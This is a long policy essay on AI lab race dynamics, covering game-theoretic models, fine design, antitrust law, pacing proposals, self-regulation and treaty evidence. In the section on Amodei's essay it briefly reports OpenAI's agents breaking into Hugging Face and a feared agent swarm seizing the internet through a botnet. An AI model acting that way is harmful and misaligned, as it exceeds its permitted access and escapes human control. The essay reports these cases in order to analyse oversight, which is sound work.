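In their game, pairs of players race through about 100 rounds of development. A safe player loses a small amount of payoff in each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe player avoids this loss and moves at a higher speed, *s*. Whoever finishes first gets a large prize, and players who finish together share it. An unsafe player also has a probability *p* of suffering a disaster that wipes out everything it has gained.

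Suppose unsafe players move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Two unsafe players then earn the prize 1.5 times as quickly as two safe ones, but lose it with probability *p*. Ignoring the small costs and gains of each round, the unsafe pair does better when 1.5(1 − *p*) is above 1, which means *p* is below about 33 percent. But an unsafe player facing a safe one takes the whole prize, so players turn to safety without outside help only when *p* is above 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would be better off if everyone were safe, but they end up unsafe.

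Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better and occasionally try something new, rather than working out the best strategy. Before a race, two players can agree to be safe. Some players keep this promise, some make it and cheat, and others refuse to make it and do as they like. Some of those who keep it also punish cheats, which slows both the cheat and the punisher. In another version, an outside institution punishes the cheats, so no player is slowed by punishing another.

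When the risk is low, punishing all unsafe behaviour can make players safer than is good for them as a group, especially if punishment lowers the punisher's payoff a little and the target's a lot. Voluntary promises avoid this, because players who want to move fast can refuse to promise. When the risk is in the middle range, promises often produce more safety than blanket punishment does, particularly when punishment lowers the punisher's payoff about as much as the promise-breaker's. Players can avoid the penalty by refusing to promise, but they can't then exploit those who are willing to promise, who play unsafe against anyone who refuses. If punishment is inefficient, some players still break their promises.

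Two assumptions limit how far this result applies to AI labs: a disaster hurts only the player that took the risk, and "better off as a group" means better for the racers. If each disaster also harmed outsiders as much as it harmed the risk-taker, unsafe play would be worthwhile overall only when *p* was below about 17 percent. For a catastrophe that killed many people, the limit would be far lower. The model's argument against over-regulation therefore applies much more to commercial failures than to the dangers that labs' safety frameworks address.

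Players in this model also can't withdraw a promise once the race has begun, but Anthropic has withdrawn one. The White House accord is voluntary, like the promises in the model, but it lacks the penalty for cheating that Han and colleagues consider essential.

### How large a fine will labs accept?

In Han and colleagues' model, the institution never punishes an honest player by mistake. A real inspector might, and a lab that expects this may refuse to join an agreement. We can see the problem by adding a choice to the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. In that game, each lab got 6 if both kept the safeguard and 3 if both dropped it, and a lab that dropped it alone got 8.

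Suppose the agreement collapses if a lab refuses to join, so that staying out is worth 3. Let *p* be the chance that the regulator punishes a cheat, *f* the chance that it wrongly punishes an honest member, and *F* the fine. Honest membership is worth 6 − *fF*, and cheating is worth 8 − *pF*. A lab will join and keep the safeguard only if honest membership beats both alternatives, which requires

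2/(*p* − *f*) < *F* < 3/*f*.

The fine must be high enough to deter cheating but low enough to keep honest labs in the agreement. With a 25 percent chance of punishing a cheat and a 5 percent chance of punishing an honest lab, any fine between 10 and 60 will work. If the chance of punishing an honest lab rises to 15 percent, the lower and upper limits both become 20, and no fine works.

Better detection would solve this problem. If the regulator could punish half of all cheats while wrongly punishing 15 percent of honest labs, any fine between about 6 and 20 would work. Raising *p* lowers the minimum fine without affecting the maximum, while reducing *f* lowers the minimum and raises the maximum. But a regulator that becomes more suspicious will probably raise both *p* and *f*. That deters cheating more only if *p* rises by more than *f*, and it always makes joining less attractive.

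The acceptable range of fines also depends on who else joins. If an important rival stayed outside and honest membership was worth 4 instead of 6, the maximum fine in the 5 percent case would fall from 60 to 20. In the worst case, rivals would keep their safeguards whether or not a given lab joined. Staying out would then be worth 8, and no fine could persuade the lab to join, because the regulator can't fine a lab that never joined. A national law avoids this problem as long as the lab stays in the country, which is one argument for compulsory membership.

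### How much faster do labs go because they compete?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) builds a quantitative model of a race between three identical labs. Each lab decides what share of its compute to use to make its AI more capable. The race starts with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe during the race could destroy every lab's stake. Safety research gradually lowers this risk, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability with more protection, but a faster lab has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

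Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab would accept it. Three labs acting under a common rule would need only to make up for getting their profits a month later, so the required reduction is the monthly discount rate, *r*, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent. For *N* competing labs, it is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

The first part is *N* times *r* because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second part comes from the contest, where *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, set at one-half, and *κ* measures how much a head start helps. Gan sets *κ* at 0.075 per month, which means a year's lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of beating it by about 2.5. For three labs the formula gives 0.75 + 7.5, or roughly 8.3 percent a month, 33 times what labs under a common rule would require.

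| Arrangement | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

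Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Smaller acts of restraint might not slow rivals at all. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is large enough and speed up if it is smaller. In the main example, the prize is exactly at the threshold between the two, so rivals don't respond.

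Gan also finds that labs would race faster if they had to do more safety research but faced no limit on their speed. When the share of compute used for safety rises from 5 to 25 percent, the three labs increase their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54 percent. With the same safety share under a common rule, the chance of catastrophe is about 4 percent. Gan concludes that the White House accord, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed, would not slow the race.

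The model also predicts, unexpectedly, that if every lab immediately published everything it learned about building more capable AI, none could get ahead, and competing labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and colleagues, because in their model a lab learns how capable its rival is but doesn't receive the capability, so it can still gain by cutting corners. Gan notes that in practice labs publish late and incompletely, and that publishing would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

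The 18-month race and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes them as illustrative. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research, then chose the value of *κ* that would make them do so. The model therefore shows how valuable a head start would have to be for labs to race this hard, but it can't show that competition makes them do so.

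If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main example. If the chance is below about 12 percent, no value of *κ* produces the race that the model assumes. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates are between 5 and 10 percent, although a model that assumes a full-speed race should use a higher number than a survey that doesn't assume one. The direction of the results seems more reliable than their size. Under a wide range of assumptions, a lab that bears only part of the danger and can win a prize by being early will go faster than the labs would jointly choose.

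### Can a single lab keep its promises?

A lab might promise to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below some ceiling, and also promise its investors or its government not to delay development by more than a year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines when a lab can keep both promises. The answer depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody knows.

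In Gan's example, the most capable model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows without safety research. Getting below the ceiling means halving the danger almost six times. If a lab devoted all its compute to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the whole job at least 17.2 months. A full-speed race takes 18 months and the promise allows 12 more, so the lab has 30. It can meet both the ceiling and the deadline only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the example assumes, and at that minimum it would have no compute left to build the model.

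Gan proposes doing the safety research first. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so a lab that starts development a year later has four times as much. It can then follow the original development schedule with one-eighth of its compute instead of one-half, and spend much of the rest on safety. The strategy works even if safety research is only slightly more productive than the theoretical minimum; the required margin is at most 21 percent. When safety research is that unproductive, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise have had over five years. If safety research is as productive as the example assumes, customers lose the least, about 4 percent, when the lab begins with 7.5 months of safety research.

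The rival is only a deadline in this model, so the model can't show whether the lab would want to keep its promises. But it does show how a sincere promise can fail. A lab that promises a fixed level of safety within a fixed time is betting that its future research will be productive enough. If it isn't, the lab must break its promise on either safety or timing. Anthropic's old policy had a similar weakness, since it committed the company to safeguards that it later said it could not achieve alone.

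### What the results depend on

All these models treat restraint as a problem of incentives, and in most of them safety suffers because a lab gains by being ahead. The results depend on how much it gains. If a head start helps half as much as Gan assumes, three racing labs devote 8 percent of their compute to capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. If it helps twice as much, they devote 95 percent, and the chance rises to 81 percent. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the same kind of change can determine whether publishing capabilities is safe. Each modeled race has a single prize or a single winner, but real labs can profit from coming second, and a lab that leads this year may not lead next year.

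The competitors in these models are also more alike than real labs. Armstrong and colleagues let teams differ in capability but not in how much they fear a disaster, and Gan's three labs are identical. With identical labs, the same rule suits everyone. A real agreement would have to satisfy both a leader that wants to protect its position and a follower that wants to catch up. A rule that kept both in their current positions would favour the leader.

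The modellers also assume that each team knows how much its safety level reduces the risk of disaster. A team in Armstrong and colleagues' model that chooses *s* = 0.8 knows it has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. But Anthropic often couldn't tell whether its models had crossed a danger threshold. If several labs each make an honest but uncertain estimate of the same risk, the one with the lowest estimate will be the most willing to go ahead. Labs could then take too much risk even if none of them wanted to race.

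The competitors also don't adjust as the race goes on. Gan's labs choose one research share and keep it, and Han and colleagues' unsafe players are unsafe in every round. Labs that watched one another for years could choose to show restraint only if their rivals did, which might make cooperation easier, but they could also learn to hide what they were doing.

Nobody has tested any of these models against the decisions of AI labs. A good test would compare how much compute a lab spends on capability research before and after a rival slows down. The pauses of 2026 might have provided one, but labs don't regularly publish these figures, and OpenAI's incidents gave every lab a new reason to be careful at the same time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a companion to Gan's other papers, does cite one lab's accounts for 2026, which show that at least 73 percent of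 its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. However, that figure doesn't separate spending on making models more capable from spending on making them safer.

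## Can competing labs bind one another, or does it take a law?

In Gan's model, one lab's restraint achieved only about a quarter of what a common rule did. Labs could try to write a common rule themselves, but they would need someone to enforce it, and in the United States, competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly may be breaking competition law.

### What competition law forbids

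Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". It does not apply to a company acting alone, so Anthropic's six-week delay is lawful under this section if Anthropic decided on it independently. If two labs agree to delay, the section applies, even if the agreement is unwritten.

Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, or "per se". If competitors fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, a plaintiff has to prove little more than the agreement itself. Courts judge most other agreements case by case, under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefit.

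Safety is not by itself a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 a professional society that forbade engineers to compete on price argued before the Supreme Court that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the society was right about the danger, and added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. Labs that defended a joint slowdown by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be making a similar argument.

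A joint safety standard is easier to defend, because it can help customers compare products and trust them. But competitors can also abuse standards. *Allied Tube* (1988) concerned a proposal to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring in a fire-safety code. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code, and the proposal failed by four votes. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against a steel company. It said that standards can benefit competition when they rest on objective expert judgment and are set through a procedure that members with an economic interest in stifling competition cannot bias.

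Agreements about the pace of innovation have also led to lawsuits. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. A pact among AI labs would delay a dangerous technology rather than a protective one, but like the carmakers' alleged pact, it would be an agreement among rivals not to outdo one another.

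An agreement among AI labs to run the same tests and publish the results probably carries little legal risk, since each lab can still train and release whatever it likes. An agreement not to release a model that fails a test is riskier, because it can keep a product off the market. An agreement not to start a training run before January looks much like a limit on output. A court might still weigh it case by case, because judges hesitate to condemn an unfamiliar kind of agreement automatically.

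The legally safest agreements may do the least to slow a race. Gan found that labs required to do more safety research, with no limit on their speed, would race faster.

An illegal pact is also hard to enforce. If lab A breaks it, lab B can't sue, because courts don't enforce contracts that violate the Sherman Act. The Justice Department offers leniency to the first member of a criminal cartel to confess, which gives each member a reason to betray the others. The risk of damages also makes cooperation less attractive. In the two-lab example, each lab got 6 if both kept the safeguard and 3 if both dropped it. If keeping it by agreement carried a one-in-five chance of paying damages of 15, each lab's expected payoff would fall from 6 to 3, the same as if both had dropped it.

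### The lawsuit against the labs

On 18 September 2026 four consumers filed a class action in federal court in Northern California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint alleges that the four companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products. The plaintiffs want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

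The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. In his September essay, Amodei called for labs to coordinate and said that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company did not intend to wait for an exemption or for legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as an acceptance. They also argue that the labs would not have discussed a waiver unless they knew that coordination was legally risky.

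The complaint does not allege that the labs' safety concerns are fake. After the engineers' case, the plaintiffs don't need to show that.

The plaintiffs need to show an agreement, and a general endorsement of "pacing" doesn't specify how slowly a lab should go. Lehane's statement is more damaging because it describes contact between competitors, but much depends on whether the labs discussed shared tests or release dates. The plaintiffs must also show that they paid more or got worse products. That may be difficult, since Google, one of the defendants, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

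No court had considered the claims when Stan wrote, two days after the filing. Judges dismiss many such cases early for lack of plausible evidence of an agreement. If this one survives, the plaintiffs could demand the labs' internal messages, and that prospect alone gives company lawyers a reason to discourage frank conversations with rivals.

Federal agencies have given companies little general guidance on how far competitors can legally collaborate. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew the guidelines they had issued on the subject in 2000. A company can still ask the Justice Department whether it intends to challenge a specific plan, but a favourable answer doesn't stop consumers from suing.

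### Do the labs need an exemption?

The case against a new antitrust exemption is that labs can already do a lot without one. They can share information about incidents, adopt common tests and admit outside evaluators without agreeing on how fast to develop AI. If a joint research venture notifies the government, federal law prevents courts from treating it as automatically illegal and limits damages to the actual harm. A president can also sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors under the Defense Production Act, which gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies for the pandemic.

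That last option depends on the president, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump has rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants governments to host discussions between labs and grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety. The strongest reason for an exemption is that courts are most likely to condemn the limits that are most likely to slow a race.

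Some critics consider the idea a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. An agreement that held every lab at its current speed would protect the leader's position and might save every lab money. These are good reasons to keep a waiver narrow. It could require a government official and a full record at every meeting, forbid discussion of prices or customers, and expire after a year or two. A waiver would permit labs to agree, but it wouldn't make them agree or punish a lab that cheated.

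Labs don't need an antitrust waiver to ask for a law together. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that competitors may jointly lobby the government, even for rules that would restrict competition. A law would also apply to labs that would never have joined a pact.

### Amodei's September essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable models. The other is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers of powerful models from the weak ones they had. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce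 the risk.

The Anthropic co-founder's plan has three steps: evaluators embedded in every frontier lab, common standards and limits on the speed of AI development among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. He acknowledged that laws take time and said companies should meanwhile "voluntarily work together to set standards", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

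The evaluators are meant to check whether a lab is keeping its other promises. They would have continuing access to the lab's offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings with limited exceptions for security and confidentiality. They would examine how the lab trains its models as well as the finished product, because a lab could otherwise drop a safeguard during training without outsiders noticing. Evaluators would make a broken promise more likely to be detected, but they couldn't penalize the lab for it.

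A lab that admits evaluators voluntarily also decides how much they see. Mowshowitz attributes the gaps in evaluators' access partly to trade secrets, which even a well-meaning company has reason to hide. A law could give evaluators a right to access and specify who chooses and pays them.

### A law to slow the frontier

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a federal law based on five principles. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) and La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* summarise them:

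| Principle | What the law would require | How outsiders could respond |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk assessment** | An assessment before a lab trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents | Evaluators or regulators would see sensitive material that the lab doesn't publish |
| **Testing and auditing** | Tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks by an agency or licensed third parties | The government could block training, internal use or release |
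| **Embedded evaluators** | Employee-like access for outside assessors | Evaluators could check the lab's practices and report problems |
| **Speed limit** | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build its successor | An agency could extend the wait |
| **Pacing** | Safeguards that match a model's capabilities at each threshold | Regulators could block training or deployment |

The power to block models is the biggest change from the voluntary promises. Labs can give less weight to a fine that is larger than they could ever pay, but they earn nothing from a blocked model. The power also covers models that a lab uses only internally, where recursive self-improvement would happen.

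However, regulators would have to recognise a dangerous model in time. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can do this reliably, and that judging models case by case will therefore fail. This uncertainty makes the burden of proof important. An inconclusive test keeps a model off the market if the lab must show that it is safe, but lets it through if the agency must show that it is dangerous. Anthropic's biological tests were often inconclusive.

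Mowshowitz supports making the risk assessments compulsory but similarly doubts that a law could specify one that a determined lab couldn't game. He notes that the major labs already test their models before release, and that a requirement to test achieves little unless a bad result has consequences.

Under Amodei's proposal, a lab that complied with the new law could still be sued for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. States could also pass stricter laws in most areas.

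### How much would a waiting period slow a lab?

Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He wants people to have time to study a new model before it helps build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It applies to each model that advances the frontier but exempts safety research. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

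A simple example shows what the wait would do. Suppose that a lab could build its next model in 120 days with the help of its newest one, and that research goes half as fast with the older one. During the wait the lab carries on with the older model, so it loses half of the waiting time:

| Time to build the next model without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 127 days | 165 days |
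| 60 days | 67 days | 105 days |

A 14-day wait adds 6 percent to the slower cycle and 12 percent to the faster one. A 90-day wait adds 38 and 75 percent. The wait therefore has a larger effect as self-improvement speeds up, which is what a control rod should do. But it doesn't stop the acceleration in this example, since a lab with a 90-day wait still builds its next model sooner as its research gets faster.

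Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely dangerous AI. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, but labs would lose less time than that because they could keep working with older models. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI also thinks the proposed waits are too short, and says that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

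The rule would also be hard to enforce from outside the lab. A regulator can see whether a lab has released a model, but not whether its researchers used the model yesterday to design a better training method. Someone would need access to internal records and would have to decide whether a project counted as safety research. The speed limit depends heavily on the embedded evaluators, so a lab that restricts them could weaken both the evaluations and the speed limit.

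### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

OpenAI has also come to support stricter regulation. In its blueprint for a federal law, published earlier in 2026, it called for compulsory evaluations by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, but said that CAISI should not "approve or block deployments", according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. It also asked Congress to override state laws on the same risks. But on 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national requirements and supported continued state initiatives, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026).

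On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and as human abilities grow. A lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

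OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually appear in a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

For four words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words, and a lower perplexity is better.

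Perplexity is easy to calculate and falls fairly smoothly as models improve, but it has weaknesses as a legal limit. Scores are comparable only if every lab uses the same text and divides it into units the same way. Extra training on particular tasks, or more computing time for each answer, can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A lab could also stay within the limit by making its model predict text slightly worse while keeping its useful skills. Language models overtook people at guessing the next word years ago, so perplexity alone can't show how a model's other abilities compare with a person's.

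The proposal has bigger gaps in enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Altman calls it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. Until someone supplies these details, the limits would bind a lab no more than its own published policy does. A private agreement among the labs to adopt the limits would also cap the quality of their products, which could expose them to the same kind of lawsuit as an agreement on pace.

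### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause the development of advanced AI until the country has comprehensive federal regulations. Sanders compares the situation to driving towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough.

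The permanent ban would be harder to enforce than the pause, because someone would have to judge when a system surpasses people. A model can be far better than experts at mathematics and worse than a child at something else. If the only proof is a finished system, the government would detect the breach too late. Breaches of a pause are easier to detect, because a large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity.

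A fine after a catastrophe would be of little use, so the bill's ban would need inspections or controls on computing power before training starts. It would have one advantage over Amodei's plan. Labs that wanted to resume training would have a strong incentive to help pass comprehensive regulations, because the ban would last until those existed. At present, labs can keep working even if Congress passes no regulations.

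Amodei opposes a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes labs can build it safely. The president could also veto any bill that slows the labs, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override the veto.

### Would a self-regulatory body work?

Instead of creating a new federal agency, the government could supervise a body that the industry runs. The usual model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private organisation funded by its members, but nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong to it. It inspects firms and can fine them, suspend them or expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules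 and can review its punishments.

FINRA therefore has ways to handle detection, punishment and penalties. A similar body for AI could hire experts at industry salaries and update its tests faster than Congress can amend a law. If Congress put a federal agency in charge of the body's rules, courts would also be less likely to treat its decisions as a conspiracy between competitors.

All of this depends on compulsory membership, which only a law can create. If membership were voluntary, a lab that expected punishment could resign. Under the White House accord, each company is asked to hire its own auditor, and there is no common inspector or power to expel members.

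FINRA's predecessor shows how self-regulation can fail. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers in many Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The dealers later paid about $1 billion to settle a class action. The Securities and Exchange Commission censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to supervise the market properly.

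AI would be a harder case because there are so few frontier labs. No single firm has much influence over the inspectors in an organisation with thousands of members, but a body with five or six would depend on each of them for a large share of its budget. Expelling one could also remove a main competitor of the rest. Independent directors and a fixed levy would help, but the supervising agency would still need enough expertise to notice when the body was being lenient.

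### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of its regulator or uses regulation to keep out competitors. David Sacks, the presidential adviser who interprets Amodei's plan this way, also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, saying it used fear to win rules that would damage startups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported an exemption for smaller firms in California's transparency law and that startups were among its customers. OpenAI likewise wants federal requirements to apply only to the few labs with the resources to build frontier models.

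Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, is not persuaded by such exemptions. Freedom Bunker quotes his argument that rules aimed at labs with large legal teams let incumbents write the rules and shut others out. A startup would indeed become subject to these rules just as it became a serious rival, but a company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford an audit. If a statutory waiting period applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own does, it would slow the leader and let followers catch up. A company that wanted only to protect its lead would be unlikely to propose that.

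The risk that labs will influence their regulators is harder to dismiss. Hot Air, a conservative opinion site, claims that money, friendships and marriage connect Anthropic to many of the organisations that might audit the industry. The article is polemical, but the field is small, and many people who can evaluate a frontier model have worked for a lab or received its funding, or might want a job there. A law could let the government assign evaluators, pay them from a levy on all labs and bar them from joining a lab they had recently inspected. Le Pogam worries that regulators could abuse the power to stop a model. Amodei's outline would require them to follow a defined administrative process, though that protects labs only if they can appeal quickly.

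Other critics fear rules that are too weak. Westover and Sheffield warn that labs could continue to act dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research organisation LawAI, likes many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October 2026. The draft would have overridden certain state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. The government would have had to prove that danger, in the cases where evidence is hardest to get.

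Amodei has promised to make passing his five principles a top priority. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will vigorously oppose strong legislation instead. Bullock suggests settling the matter by writing the bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

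## When have treaties changed behaviour in other fields?

An American law would not bind a lab in China, so Amodei's plan ends with coordination between rival governments. Governments have made treaties about many other dangerous or profitable things. Most kinds that researchers have measured had no detectable effect, but a few treaties transformed an industry or eliminated a class of weapons.

### What the statistics show

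The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), which searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects quantitatively. According to *Do international treaties work?*, a Nautilus interview with one of the researchers, only about 82 of these studies gave enough detail to combine, and they covered 53 treaties.

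The studies measured different things, from trade to child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. An estimate of 6 with a standard error of 2 has a Z of 3, and so does an estimate of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.2. This method is therefore better at showing whether treaties had an effect than how large it was.

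Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect as groups, although individual treaties may have worked. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman add that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful results, including more child labour. They suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for breaking them.

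The team also compared four kinds of clause in treaties outside trade and finance. Treaties with enforcement clauses, which let members impose financial sanctions or expel a country, tended to work better. Clauses on complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This fits the two-lab prisoner's dilemma, in which the prospect of being caught deters a lab only if a penalty follows.

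However, governments choose which treaties have enforcement clauses. The clauses will look more effective than they are if governments accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep, and less effective if they add penalties mainly where the temptation to cheat is greatest.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, describes enforcement that worked. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus fruit. These would have started less than a year before a presidential election that Florida might decide. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the retaliation was due. The threat was credible because the EU could aim it at one country. By contrast, a country that responded to a rival's pollution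 by polluting more would harm everyone, including itself.

### Would they have done it anyway?

Most states comply with most of the treaties they sign. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept this but argue that compliance is often high because states write treaties that require little of them. Suppose six countries out of ten would give up a weapon without a treaty. If those six sign a ban and the other four don't, every member complies and every non-member has the weapon, but the treaty hasn't changed any country's behaviour.

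Political scientists disagree about how much this selection problem matters. von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, re-examined a commitment under the International Monetary Fund's treaty not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade. Beth Simmons had earlier found that countries that made the commitment tended to keep it. Von Stein adjusted for the conditions that led countries to sign and concluded that the treaty mostly selected countries that were going to comply anyway. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that her statistical method relied on strong assumptions, and that a treaty can both select willing members and constrain their behaviour afterwards.

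The selection problem also affects another of Hoffman's findings. He reports in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that studies found much smaller effects from ratifying a treaty than from signing it, and none from its entry into force. He takes this as evidence that treaties work by changing norms, but it could also mean that governments sign treaties when they have already started to change.

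An AI agreement could have the same problem. If labs promised only to hire auditors they already wanted, perfect compliance would be little evidence that the agreement had changed their behaviour. Individual cases can help because they sometimes show what a government was planning before it joined.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. No world government could force countries to join. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models agreements of this kind, which last only if each country prefers to join and comply given what the others will do. In these models, agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource, because each country can benefit from the others' restraint without limiting its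 own use.

The protocol's members got around this by threatening to ban trade with non-members in the chemicals and in products containing them, which made it expensive to stay out. In an invented example, eleven countries each gain 1 from trading these goods with each of the other ten, and joining costs a country 2 because substitutes are more expensive. Under the ban, members and non-members can trade these goods only within their own group. A country benefits from other countries' cuts whether or not it joins, so that benefit doesn't affect its choice.

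| How many of the other ten have joined | Value of joining | Value of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
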